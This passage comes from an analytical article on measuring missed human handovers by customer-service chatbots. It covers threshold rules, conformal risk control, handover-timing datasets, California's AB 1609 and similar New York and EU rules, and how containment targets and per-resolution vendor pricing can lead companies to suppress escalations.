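If a handover costs $8, an error costs $40 and staff are right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.70 instead of 0.80. A handover is then worthwhile only if the human is at least 20 percentage points more likely than the bot to be right.

The full formula also includes the cost of continuing without help. If a handover would save the customer $3 worth of further time with the bot, the threshold rises by 3/40, from 0.70 to 0.775. The bot should therefore escalate more readily early in a conversation, when there is more time to save.

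Learning to defer estimates *q* separately for each case. A program trains on examples that include both the model's answer and a human's, and learns which of them to trust with which kind of case. Suppose the bot has a 60% chance of being right about each of two parcels. The first is probably lost, and staff who can open a search get such cases right 95% of the time. The second is stuck in customs. Staff see the same tracking page as the bot and get such cases right 70% of the time. The simple rule escalates both. Learning to defer escalates only the first, because staff are 35 percentage points more likely than the bot to get it right, compared with 10 points for the second.

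The customs customer may well leave with a wrong answer, but by this standard the bot did not miss an escalation, because a handover would probably not have been worth its cost. A reviewer who asks only whether the bot was wrong will disagree.

The training method also affects whether adding experts helps. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compares several ways of training systems to defer to experts, using different numbers of experts. In one set of tests, only the paper's proposed method was more accurate than the model alone at every number of experts. With some of the others, adding people could have made a company's results worse.

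The greater obstacle for support teams is the selective labels problem. The method requires knowing how well humans would have handled the conversations the bot kept, but the company only has records of how well they handled the ones the bot escalated. A later section covers experimental findings on the benefit of bringing in a person.

### Conformal risk control

A company that can't agree on the cost of an error might prefer to set a limit on errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* points out that such a limit fixes a tolerance for mistakes, whereas Chow's rule follows from their price. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold that respects the limit without having to assume that the confidence scores are real probabilities. A company that wants the bot to keep and get wrong at most 5% of all conversations could proceed as follows:

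1. Draw 1,000 past conversations at random, including ones the bot escalated, and have reviewers judge whether the bot's answer was right or would have been.
2. For each possible threshold, count the conversations that the bot would have kept and got wrong. Call this number *k*.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (*k* + 1) ÷ (1,000 + 1) is no more than 5%, and stays so at every higher one. Here *k* can be at most 49.

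The extra 1 in the fraction is a small safety margin for the next conversation, which nobody has checked.

The limit applies to all conversations, so it should be compared with the 5.6% in the running example, not with the missed share or the miss rate. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains that the basic method works for losses that move in only one direction as the threshold changes. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of errors the bot keeps, but it can increase the missed share because the number of contained conversations also falls. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a related method, Learn Then Test, that a company can use to limit the missed share. The method tests each threshold separately and accepts only those whose error rate is below the limit with high confidence.

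The basic method can limit the miss rate if the company calibrates only on conversations that needed a human. Suppose 256 of the 1,000 did, and the company will tolerate a miss rate of 10%. It then chooses the lowest threshold at which the bot would have kept no more than 24 of them. This is probably the most useful version for measuring missed escalations, since adding easy conversations can't make the result look better.

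An overall limit can also hide failures in a small group. If fraud reports make up a tenth of conversations, the bot could mishandle half of them and still be within a 5% limit across all conversations. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) shows the same problem for AI agents that call software tools, and solves it by setting a separate threshold for each group.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It holds on average over all the samples the company might have drawn, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) stresses, so a company with an unlucky sample can end up with a true error rate above 5%. It also assumes that past and future conversations are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have arrived in any order. Support requests often violate this:

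- The company launches a product or changes its returns policy, and customers ask questions that were not in the sample.
- An outage brings in hundreds of nearly identical conversations, so the bot gets either almost all of them right or almost all of them wrong.
- The vendor updates the model behind the bot, and a score of 0.8 no longer means what it did.
- Customers learn which phrases get them to a person and start using them.

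*Beyond Aggregate Risk* proves that when conversations change, the error rate is at most the original limit plus the total variation distance between the old and new conversations, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If a tenth of next month's conversations concern a product recall unlike anything in the sample, and the rest are unchanged, the 5% limit rises to 15%. Calibrating again on newly labeled conversations restores the 5% limit. The company therefore has to keep reviewing conversations after the first calibration, and it has to find out about the recall before new labels can help.

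### Predicting the moment to hand over

A bot can hand over after any message, and a correct handover may come too late. The discussion so far leaves out this timing because it treats escalation as one decision per conversation. In *Time to Transfer*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020) built some of the first datasets for this problem. They collected 7,500 customer-service conversations about clothing and makeup from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and experts marked each message as "transferable" or "normal". A message was transferable if the customer asked for a human, received an unsatisfactory answer or expressed a negative emotion. Repetition by the customer or the bot sometimes counted too.

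Ordinary accuracy scores treat a handover one message early as completely wrong. Liu and colleagues introduced a more tolerant score that gives a predicted handover exp(−*d*²/(2*T*²)) points, where *d* is its distance in messages from the nearest transferable message and *T* is the tolerance. Being one message off earns 0.61 points with a tolerance of one message and 0.95 with a tolerance of three. An optional setting penalizes late handovers more than early ones. The score is zero if the model predicts no handover in a conversation that needed one, or predicts one in a conversation that needed none.

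The score is flawed as a measure of missed escalations because it compares each prediction with the nearest transferable message, not the first. In one of the paper's own examples, the bot gives a long and irrelevant answer at message 7, the customer is still confused at message 9, and at message 12 the customer asks whether any human is there. All three messages are transferable, so a model that waits until message 12 to predict a transfer gets a perfect score.

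Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, labeled 13,540 more Taobao conversations by the same rules and compared the labels with customers' ratings. Satisfaction tended to be lower when the transferable messages came late. This doesn't show that an earlier handover would have helped, because a conversation that ends badly will usually get a poor rating anyway.

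*5 Best LLMs for Customer Support, Based on Our Own Research* (2026) reports a test by Qiscus, a company that sells customer-service software. Three of Qiscus' own support experts labeled 4,265 messages from 100 real conversations. The company tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, in two designs. In the single-agent design, one model answers questions and decides when to hand over to a human. In the multi-agent design, several components have separate roles, and one routes difficult cases to a human.

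Qiscus' *AI Escalation Management* concludes that the single-agent design holds on to customers too long and the multi-agent design lets them go too soon. The two multi-agent figures in the second column below follow from its other published scores:

| Design and model | Transferable messages flagged | Normal messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 8% |
| Single-agent, GPT-4.1 | 64% | 23% |
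| Multi-agent, GPT-4.1 | 82% | 45% |
| Multi-agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 54% |

Each row flags more of both kinds of message than the one above it, as would happen with a higher confidence threshold. For GPT-4.1, the multi-agent design caught 18 points more of the transferable messages but wrongly flagged 22 points more of the normal ones, so it escalated more readily without getting better at telling them apart. For Gemini, it escalated more readily and also got better at telling them apart. Qiscus' *Single vs Multi Agent AI for CS* ranks the multi-agent design first on the macro F1 score, which weights the two kinds of message equally and so ignores how serious each kind of mistake is.

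Qiscus notes that the first row counts messages, so a bot that hands over in the middle of a conversation still scores poorly on the messages before the handover. The row therefore doesn't show that 71% of customers who needed a human failed to reach one. The average conversation had about 36 transferable messages. If the bot's flags were spread evenly among them, it would hand over after three or four. If the flags were concentrated in a few conversations, many customers would never reach a person. The published figures don't distinguish these cases.

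Qiscus's advice on setting the threshold is backwards. *AI Escalation Management* explains that the bot hands over a case when its confidence is below the threshold, but later warns that setting the threshold too high makes the bot keep cases. Under that rule, a high threshold makes the bot hand over more cases. A manager trying to fix a bot that escalates too late would, on this advice, lower the threshold and make the problem worse.

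The datasets also differ in how often a message needs a human. Experts marked about 19% of messages as transferable in the 2020 Taobao data, 7% to 8% in the 2021 data and 85% in the Qiscus data. A model that flagged every message would be right 85% of the time on the Qiscus data and less than 10% of the time on the 2021 data, so a company can't expect a threshold or precision score from one dataset to hold for its own customers.

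## The view that the customer's request decides

On the fifth view, a customer who asks for a human should get one, so every such request that the bot refuses, ignores or obstructs is a missed escalation, however good the bot's answer was. A bot that follows a cost threshold will sometimes miss escalations in this sense, because it will keep a customer who has asked for a person when it is confident in its own answer.

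The consumer advocate Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, treats escalation on request as a matter of rights. Another argument is practical, since customers know things the bot doesn't. They may have already tried the same advice twice, or have a problem that is hard to describe in a chat window. Using requests as the standard also makes missed escalations easier to measure, because a request usually appears in the transcript and nobody has to guess what a human agent would have achieved.

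### California's law

California has turned a version of this view into law. The governor signed Assembly Bill 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, four weeks after the Assembly approved the final version by 58 votes to 18, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, and protects customers whose account address is in California. Such a business has three main duties toward a customer who wants a person:

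1. During its regular business hours, it must offer a simple way to request a human agent on every platform it uses for customer service. A commonly understood command, menu choice or spoken request is enough.
2. After a request, it must make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to give a specific appointment within one business day.
3. Once the customer has reached an agent, it must make a good-faith effort to keep each hold under 15 minutes and all waiting under an hour in total.

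A business that gives customers no way to ask for a person breaks the law whatever its intentions. The time limits require only effort, so a business meets them if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance, even if some customers wait longer. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, overstates this duty by writing that a human must pick up within 15 minutes. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) is more accurate in saying that businesses must try to connect customers to a person in that time or call back.

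The law seems to let the business choose between a quick connection and an appointment. An earlier draft, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, let the customer choose and required an estimate of the wait. The enacted text has neither provision. A business could apparently offer everyone a next-day appointment, which is fine for a billing question but not for someone whose account is under attack.

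The exemptions are substantial. They cover hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, and lines that only employees or other businesses use. The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The law also excuses failures due to emergencies, outages and unforeseen circumstances. It exempts services that are subject to the state's telecommunications or water service rules only if they comply with those rules, which is narrower than Doctorow's complaint that the law leaves out phone companies, internet providers and utilities.

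Only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the text is unclear about whether each customer counts as a separate violation. If a business unlawfully failed 120 customers, the maximum penalty would be $1,195,000 if each customer counted separately and $5,000 if the whole episode counted as one violation.

### New York and the European Union

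New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026. In *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026), the commissioner, Samuel Levine, accuses companies of hiding behind technology to ignore complaints and "stymie refunds". Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that the rule would cover phone menus as well as chatbots. Failing to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human would be a deceptive practice. The rule was still a proposal on 4 November, according to a law-firm notice of that date, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026).

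*Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a New York City rule that would create a rebuttable presumption rather than an absolute right to a person. The city would presume that a business with an automated system and no route to a human is breaking the rule, and the business could try to prove otherwise. The standard route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If no agent is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can choose one of seven alternatives, which include a callback with a stated time frame, a phone number or an email address. Under the counting rule in *SCOPE*, a promised callback is an escalation but a phone number is not, so a business could comply with New York's rule by giving a phone number and still miss the escalation.

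The proposal is more useful for measurement than California's law. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a summary of Brinsa's article, businesses would have to count the interactions they resolved without a single-step transfer and the interactions with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. Their logs would have to distinguish customers who reached a person from those who only entered a queue or received an alternative. The 72-hour count would miss customers who returned through other channels and include those who returned about unrelated problems. The logs also would not record whether the person the customer reached fixed the problem.

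The European Union's right is older and covers only financial services contracts that consumers make at a distance, for instance online. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, if the firm uses online tools, the consumer has a right to "request and obtain human intervention" before signing, in the same language as the pre-contractual information. Member states had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026.

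The word "obtain" makes this a duty of result, unlike California's 15-minute rule, but the directive sets no time limit. After the consumer has signed, the right applies only "in justified cases". Someone deciding whether to take out a loan can therefore get a person just by asking, while an existing borrower with a question about repayments may have to show that they need one.

### Measuring what happens after a request

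Suppose 900 of the 10,000 customers in the running example ask for a human. Of these, 780 reach one and 120 do not. A company that followed each of them from the first request might find the following:

| What happened after the first request | Customers |
|---|---|
| Reached a human within 15 minutes | 650 |
| Reached a human later | 130 |
| Joined the queue but left before a human answered | 50 |
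| The bot did not recognize the request, and the customer left | 40 |
| The bot did not recognize the request, and the customer carried on with the bot | 30 |
| Total | 900 |

Several measures follow from this table:

- *Requests detected.* The bot recognized 830 of the 900 requests, or 92%.
- *Requests honored.* A human answered 780 of the 900, or 87%. The other 13% is the miss rate under this standard.
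- *Requests honored in time.* A human answered 650 of the 900 within 15 minutes, or 72%.
- *Customers who left after asking.* These number 90, or 10%, counting those who left the queue and those who left the bot.

The 120 misses have two causes. The bot put 50 customers in the queue, but they left before reaching an agent. It didn't recognize the other 70 customers' requests, so they never joined the queue. More staff might have prevented the first 50 misses but would not have prevented the other 70.

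Every measure here is a share of the customers who asked. If the company reported the average wait of the 780 who reached someone, it would leave out the 120, just as the Social Security Administration's average speed of answer leaves out callers who hung up. That average could fall as the queue grew, if the customers facing the longest waits gave up. The company also needs a rule for what counts as reaching a human. Some customers silently abandon the queue, so it is safer to count only those who wrote something after the agent joined.

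Counting the bot's replies between the customer's first request for a human and the handover helps to identify obstruction. One question about the order number may save the agent time, but a customer who has to answer five questions or ask three times has been obstructed, even if the exchange takes only four minutes. Under Intercom's rules, the conversation can count as resolved if the customer gives up at that stage.

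### How a poor detector hides its failures

The company has the table above only because it found all 900 requests. Its ordinary log contains only the 830 that the bot recognized. The company honored 780 requests, which is 94% of those in the log but 87% of the full 900. The log omits the 70 requests the bot missed, so they are not counted as failures or even as requests.

A bot that is worse at detecting requests for a person can therefore get a better score. For example, if 900 customers ask for a person and 300 of them type the word "agent", a bot that recognizes only that word and transfers all 300 would score 100% for honoring requests, even though it missed the 600 customers who wrote "can I talk to somebody" or "get me a manager".

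The log can also make waits look shorter. Suppose that at 10:00 a customer asks to talk to somebody, and the bot misses the request and replies with a question about the order. At 10:07 the customer types "agent", and a human joins at 10:20. The log shows a wait of 13 minutes, which is within California's limit, but the customer waited 20. Under the law, the wait starts at the request, so a company checking whether it meets the limit has to count from the first request.

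The company can roughly estimate the number of unrecognized requests by reading a random sample of conversations. If it reads 400 of the 6,950 contained conversations with no logged request, it should expect to find about four that do contain a request. The 95% interval for the total would then run from about 30 to 180 unrecognized requests, and the share of requests honored could be from 77% to 91%.

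Text search works better for requests than for unmet needs because customers usually state a request in their own words. The company can search every contained conversation for a broad list of terms, such as "person", "someone", "manager" and "call me", in each language its customers use, and have staff read the matches. Staff can then read a random sample of the remaining conversations to check what the search missed. Search works less well for phone calls. If the software failed to recognize "representative" during the call, the transcript may contain the same mistake, so reviewers have to listen to the recordings.

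The staff also need a written rule for unclear cases. "I want a human" is a request, and "this is useless" by itself probably isn't. "Is there a number I can call?" is harder to classify, but a customer who asks it is usually fed up with the bot, so it seems reasonable to count it as a request.

### Customers who ask by habit

Many people ask for an agent before they have tried the bot. Suppose this time that reviewers read all 900 conversations and decide that 350 customers needed a human and that the bot could have helped the other 550. Of those 550, 480 reached a human anyway and 70 did not.

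The 480 handovers cost the company $3,840, at $8 each. They also take up agents' time while other customers wait, including some with worse problems. A critic can fairly object that this standard puts the customer who always types "agent" ahead of one who answers the bot's questions about a stolen account.

Defenders reasonably reply that habits come from experience. Someone who asks for a person straight away may have wasted half an hour on an earlier bot, and refusing the request is a poor way to change that customer's mind. Doctorow adds that a company whose bot is as good as a person has nothing to fear, because customers will freely choose the bot. This overlooks customers who never try the bot and so can't discover that it has improved.

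A company can avoid most of the conflict by putting the customer in the queue at once and letting the bot try to help during the wait. This honors the request and still spares agents some easy questions. But it makes missed escalations harder to count, because a customer who leaves the queue may have received an answer or lost patience. The company should ask customers to confirm before removing them from the queue, and count those who leave without confirming as requests it did not honor.

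### Customers who never ask

The more serious weakness is that most of the customers who needed a human may not have asked for one. Suppose that 50 of the 560 missed escalations reviewers would find in the running example came from the 120 customers who asked for a human and did not reach one. The other 510 customers, then, never asked. Some gave up, and others, like the customer whose parcel was lost, believed what the bot told them.

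A company that counted only requests for a person would miss all 510. If the bot sounded more certain but was wrong just as often, fewer customers would ask for a person, and the number of refused requests would probably fall. A drop in requests can therefore mean either that the bot is solving more problems or that customers are noticing fewer of its mistakes.

Some customers also don't know that they can ask. Those who believe they are already talking to a person have no reason to request one, so the disclosure rules in California and New York affect this measure. California requires a clear notice if the bot is likely to mislead a reasonable person. Requests may rise after a company adds such a notice, even though its bot is no worse than before.

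The objection is decisive only against treating a request as necessary for a missed escalation. Someone can hold that a request is always sufficient and that there are other reasons to hand over. The company would then combine both standards, counting a customer as needing a human if the customer asked or a reviewer judged that one was needed:

- Missed escalations: 560 found by reviewers + 70 refused requests that reviewers would have left with the bot = 630.
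- Customers who needed a human: 2,560 by the reviewers' standard + 550 others who asked = 3,110.
- Miss rate: 630 ÷ 3,110 = 20%.

The missed-escalation rate is 13% under the request standard alone and 22% under the reviewers' standard alone. The combined rate is lower than the reviewers' because the company honored most requests from customers who, according to the reviewers, didn't need a person. Reporting refused requests separately is useful because a low rate among customers who ask for a person can otherwise hide a high rate among those who don't.

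### Industry's objections and the reply

The California bill was much stricter when Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced it in January 2026. It required a live representative within five minutes (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) argued such limits were too rigid for businesses whose demand rises and falls. This is a strong point against a fixed guarantee, because a company that can answer everyone within five minutes on its busiest day has idle staff on most other days.

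The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) led a coalition against the bill. In April, CalChamber (2026) called the bill's requirements "vastly infeasible and onerous" and predicted massive costs. By May the limit was 15 minutes, and CalChamber still objected to the cost and the effect on service quality. In June, it asked whether any live representative would satisfy the limit or only one qualified to resolve the issue, and whether callbacks would count. It warned that the bill could otherwise harm consumers as well as businesses.

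Timing requests does not show whether the representatives who answer them are qualified. A company can meet a deadline cheaply by hiring people who answer quickly but can do very little. The enacted definition of an agent requires a natural person who provides customer service, but not one who can solve the customer's problem. The one-hour limit on total waiting gives customers some protection against being passed from queue to queue. Appointments also count, so the legislature gave the coalition much of what it wanted on timing.

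District 9 of the Communications Workers of America sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026). The union represents call-center workers, so it has an interest in their jobs as well as in customers' convenience. Supporters focused on access, with Zbur arguing that failing to reach a person can have serious consequences for people who need help with housing, utilities or health care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that customers can face long holds even when they can bypass the bot, which counters the suggestion that a button marked "agent" is enough.

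The coalition asked the governor for a veto anyway. In a passage Doctorow quotes, it argued that the law should "preserve human escalation when needed" and otherwise leave businesses flexible. Supporters of the request standard object to the words "when needed", because a business that pays for every handover would decide when one is needed.

The Reason Foundation also criticized the early draft for not requiring businesses to log their response times, and the enacted law doesn't require this either. A prosecutor who suspects that a company ignores requests will need evidence of when customers asked and when someone answered. Customers can save a chat, but Doctorow points out that recording a phone call in California without the other side's consent is illegal. The best evidence for calls will often be the company's own log, which leaves out the requests its bot failed to recognize.

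## Whether containment targets suppress handovers

A company that rewards its staff or vendor for containment gives them a reason to make the bot hand over less often. There is good evidence that people and AI agents respond to such targets, but very little on whether more customers of live support bots then fail to reach a human when they need one.

### From a target to a missed escalation

In the running example, the $8 cost of a handover appears in the staffing budget immediately, while most of the $40 cost of an error falls on the customer or reaches the company much later. A manager will therefore see most of the savings from avoided handovers but little of the harm from errors.

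Suppose senior management then asks for containment to rise from 70% to 80%. The people who run the bot can teach it to solve more problems, which is the purpose of the target. They also have quicker options:

- They can lower the confidence threshold below which the bot escalates.
- They can tell the bot in its prompt to escalate only as a last resort.
- If they train the model themselves, they can penalize handovers in the training reward.
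- They can take "talk to a person" off the opening menu, or show the button only after two failed answers.

Real systems have such controls. A small change to the fixed rules that control handovers in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* could make customers ask for one three times instead of once. The bot in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* chooses among four outcomes at each turn, including a handover. Its training reward already penalizes breaking response rules and taking too many steps, and a penalty for handovers would be one more term. These examples show that suppression would be easy, but they are not evidence that anyone has done it.

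Suppose the team lowers the threshold until the bot meets the target. Escalations fall from 3,000 to 2,000, and 500 of the 1,000 customers who no longer reach a human needed one:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Escalated and needed a human | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Contained | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Missed escalations | 560 | 1,060 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 80% |
| Share of escalations that were necessary | 67% | 75% |
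| Miss rate | 22% | 41% |

The share of handovers that were necessary rises because the bot has stopped making its most doubtful ones. Only half of those were necessary, compared with two thirds of all handovers. The human agents will notice that they receive fewer unnecessary handovers, so the manager has two better figures and a team that agrees the bot has improved, even though missed escalations have almost doubled.

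The company saves $8,000 on handovers. If each missed escalation costs $40, the 500 new ones cost $20,000. But if the company counts only the $10 per escalation that appears on its own books, they cost $5,000, and the change seems to save $3,000 overall.

The same 80% containment rate can produce very different miss rates. If none of the 1,000 customers had needed a human, the miss rate would have stayed at 22%, and if all of them had, it would have risen to 61%. It can't fall below 22% unless the bot solves more problems, because 2,560 customers need a human and only 2,000 reach one. In this example, meeting any containment target above 74% guarantees some missed escalations, however well the bot selects which customers to hand over.

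*Agentic Metacognition* (2025), which describes a software agent designed to predict its own failures, says a common misconception in the industry is that a high handoff rate means the AI has failed. A manager who believes this would have no reason to check anything beyond the containment rate.

### Rewarding one task among several

Economists have studied this problem for decades. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have a good measure of output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure.

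In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. With a single performance measure, the worker chooses the efforts *t* that maximize

*α* × *μ*(*t*) − *C*(*t*)

where *μ*(*t*) is the expected score, *α* is the bonus for each point and *C*(*t*) is what the effort costs the worker. The employer's benefit, *B*(*t*), isn't in this expression, so the worker has no financial reason to do anything that raises *B* without raising the score. The employer sets *α* with this in mind, to maximize

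*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*rα*²*σ*²

The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay uncertain, where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and *σ*² is the random variation in the score.

If two tasks compete for a worker's attention, a larger bonus for one draws effort away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives for the competing task should be, and that the best bonus can be zero. So a company that doesn't measure missed escalations should reward its support team for containment weakly or not at all.

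Their model also allows for scores that a worker can raise in ways the employer doesn't want, such as by manipulating accounts. Containment is one such score. Hiding the handover button takes an afternoon and may raise containment more than a month of work on the bot's answers.

The theory suggests other remedies. Employers can use constraints in place of incentives. For example, a company might require the bot to escalate every report of a stolen account, even if that lowers containment. They can also put the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. One person could work on the bot's answers and earn a bonus for good ones, while someone with no containment target decides when the bot hands over.

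Or the company can measure the neglected task. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a bot that asks customers about their problem and routes them to the right team. A separate component looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable and can direct them to a specialist phone line. The developers test it with phrases that should trigger a handoff and calculate a success rate for each kind. A team that suppressed handoffs would do worse on this measure, though scripted phrases are probably easier to recognize than real customers' problems.

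Another line of research concerns gatekeepers, workers who see a customer first and decide whether to send the customer to a specialist. *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who diagnoses each problem, then either tries to solve it or refers it. The gatekeeper is less likely to solve more complex problems. The paper derives the best referral rate for the firm from the costs of treatment by the gatekeeper and by the specialist.

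The best rate therefore depends on the problems that come in. If a storm delays thousands of parcels and the number of customers who need a human rises from 2,560 to 3,500, a bot held to 2,000 escalations will miss at least 1,500 of those customers, or 43%.

A bonus for not referring customers also changes which cases a gatekeeper keeps. Suppose the team that runs the bot counts all of the company's costs but also earns $12 for each contained conversation. Each handover then costs the team $20, which is the $8 plus the lost bonus. If an error costs $40, the cost rule's threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.50, so the team would have the bot keep conversations in which it has only a 60% chance of being right.

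*Algorithmic Gatekeeping*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, gives a reason to expect less distortion from a bot than from a person. Human gatekeepers pick up cues that aren't in the company's data. The company can't verify those cues, so it can't write a contract that fully covers them, and gatekeepers can make decisions that suit themselves. Giving the decision to an algorithm removes both the cues and the distortion. A bot has no bonus to protect, but the people who set its threshold may have one. Their setting applies to every conversation, whereas a human agent can ignore a target for a customer who is clearly in trouble.

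### Transfer penalties for human agents

The most direct evidence on transfers comes from human call-center agents. *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a US bank whose call center serves about 3 million consumers and small businesses. On calls about access to online banking, agents' transfer rates ranged from 3.8% to 36.9%. In April 2018 the managers introduced a scorecard that affected agents' bonuses and shifts. They designed it to encourage quick transfers of time-consuming problems and discourage transfers of other problems.

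Over the next six months, the median agent's transfer rate on these calls was 8.9%, down from 13.6% in the six months before. The drop was similar when comparing twelve-month periods, from 13.9% to 9.8%. The exception was the roughly 15% of agents with the highest transfer rates, among whom needless transfers were presumably most common. The comparison has no control group, so something else may have contributed. It also doesn't show whether the calls that agents stopped transferring had needed a specialist.

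The researchers then ran an experiment to separate the effect of a transfer penalty from that of lower pay for transferring. Participants recruited online played an agent with a limited amount of time. A first attempt at each request took 10 time units and succeeded half the time. If it failed, they could transfer the request and start on the next one, or make a second attempt, which took longer but always worked. They earned 100 points for each request they resolved. Some also lost 10 points for each transfer.

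A penalty should reduce transfers somewhat because it makes them less profitable. To allow for this, the researchers varied the length of the second attempt so that they could compare groups with the same financial reason to transfer. In one such pair, the earnings per time unit were:

- *No penalty, second attempt takes 25 units.* Always transferring earns (0.5 × 100) ÷ 10 = 5 points. Always continuing earns 100 ÷ (10 + 0.5 × 25) = 4.44.
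- *Penalty of 10, second attempt takes 30 units.* Always transferring earns (0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10) ÷ 10 = 4.5 points. Always continuing earns 100 ÷ (10 + 0.5 × 30) = 4.

Transferring pays 12.5% more in both cases, so participants should have done it equally often. The table shows how often they transferred in this pair and two others:

| Gain from transferring, without and with the penalty | Transfers without penalty | Transfers with penalty |
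|---|---|---|
| −12.5% and −10% | 36% | 29% |
| 12.5% and 12.5% | 65% | 55% |
| 25% and 24% | 68% | 66% |

Across all 273 participants, the penalty lowered transfers by an estimated 14 percentage points when transferring and continuing paid the same. Hathaway and colleagues found that loss aversion didn't fully explain this. They think the more complicated pay scheme led people to use the mental shortcut of avoiding the penalty. This explanation fits the last row, where the right choice was more obvious and the gap nearly disappeared.

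Participants chose the better-paying option about as often with the penalty (67%) as without it (66%), but with the penalty their mistakes leaned toward keeping requests. A second experiment, with 121 participants, varied whether another customer was waiting. In one condition, participants transferred 65% of requests when someone was waiting and 40% when nobody was. Overall, they reacted to the queue about as much as the payoffs justified. Showing agents the length of the queue may therefore be a safer way to influence transfers than penalizing each transfer.

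The experiment shows that a penalty can reduce transfers by more than its size warrants. But it contains no missed escalations in the sense used here, because the second attempt always worked, so no participant could fail a customer.

Participants who earned points only for resolved requests still transferred many requests, because a hard one used up time they could spend on easier ones. A bot can hold thousands of conversations at once, so a vendor paid per resolution has much less reason to have it transfer a hard conversation.

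Customers may respond by avoiding the bot. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (Kagan, Hathaway and Dada, 2025) reports online experiments in which people used a chatbot less often than they would have if they had minimized their expected time. A major reason was that they were reluctant to start with a gatekeeper that might not solve their problem. If a target makes a bot harder to leave, more customers may call instead, and the containment rate will not include them.

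### Charging for each resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation its bot, Fin, resolves and earns nothing from those Fin hands over. Intercom also builds much of the software that determines when Fin hands over a conversation. If Fin handled the conversations in the example, and Intercom counted the 1,000 extra contained ones as resolutions under its rules, Intercom's revenue would rise by $990, even though 500 of those customers needed a human. The company using Fin would save money, paying $0.99 for each of these conversations instead of $8. Neither company would have a short-term financial reason to object.

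*Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a complaint on Intercom's forum, describes a slightly different problem, a charge for stepping in. The poster's company makes photo equipment for places such as theme parks and museums, where a breakdown quickly creates a line of annoyed visitors. When staff see Fin give a customer the wrong steps, they join the chat to help. If the customer hasn't yet asked for a person, Intercom treats the conversation as resolved by Fin and charges for it. The company pays least if it lets the customer work through the useless steps, get frustrated and ask for a human. During a server outage, telling customers that staff were already working on the problem cost the company about a dollar per reply.

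According to bosbeest, Intercom has this rule because companies could otherwise avoid the fee by joining every chat in which Fin had answered correctly. That is a legitimate worry. Another user suggested waiving the charge and investigating accounts that step in unusually often, which seems a fair answer to both problems. An Intercom support engineer agreed that the company shouldn't penalize staff for stepping in.

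At an event on 21 May 2025, Intercom announced that it would no longer bill for conversations in which an employee replied after Fin. It soon told bosbeest that the announcement had been wrong and that it still billed for them unless the customer asked for more help. bosbeest had meanwhile checked four weeks of conversations. Fin had taken part in 40 and Intercom had marked 16 as resolved, but bosbeest disputed 9 of those. That leaves 7 of 40, or 17.5%, instead of the reported 40%. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip.)

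This is one small company's count, and its staff did step in and pay the fee, so the case shows that the incentive exists but not that anyone left customers waiting because of it. Another user in the discussion described something closer to that. While training Fin, their company asked staff not to intervene until the customer clicked "talk to a human", which was "hard for our team to watch at first". The company kept its most important customers away from the bot. But this user didn't think Intercom billed for such conversations, so the fee was probably not why staff were asked to wait.

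Vendors reply that they don't charge for failures. Zendesk bills only for resolutions that its language model has verified, and Intercom reverses the charge when a customer reopens the conversation.

These rules reduce what the vendor earns by keeping a customer who needs a human, but the vendor still earns nothing from a handover. If it keeps the conversation and the bot fails, it earns the full fee unless the failure is discovered, in which case it earns nothing. So apart from the small cost of running the bot, the vendor never does worse by keeping the conversation, even if the bot has only a 10% chance of being right.

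To change this, the contract would have to make the vendor pay for failures. If the bot has a probability *p* of being right, the vendor expects to earn

*p* × $0.99 − (1 − *p*) × penalty

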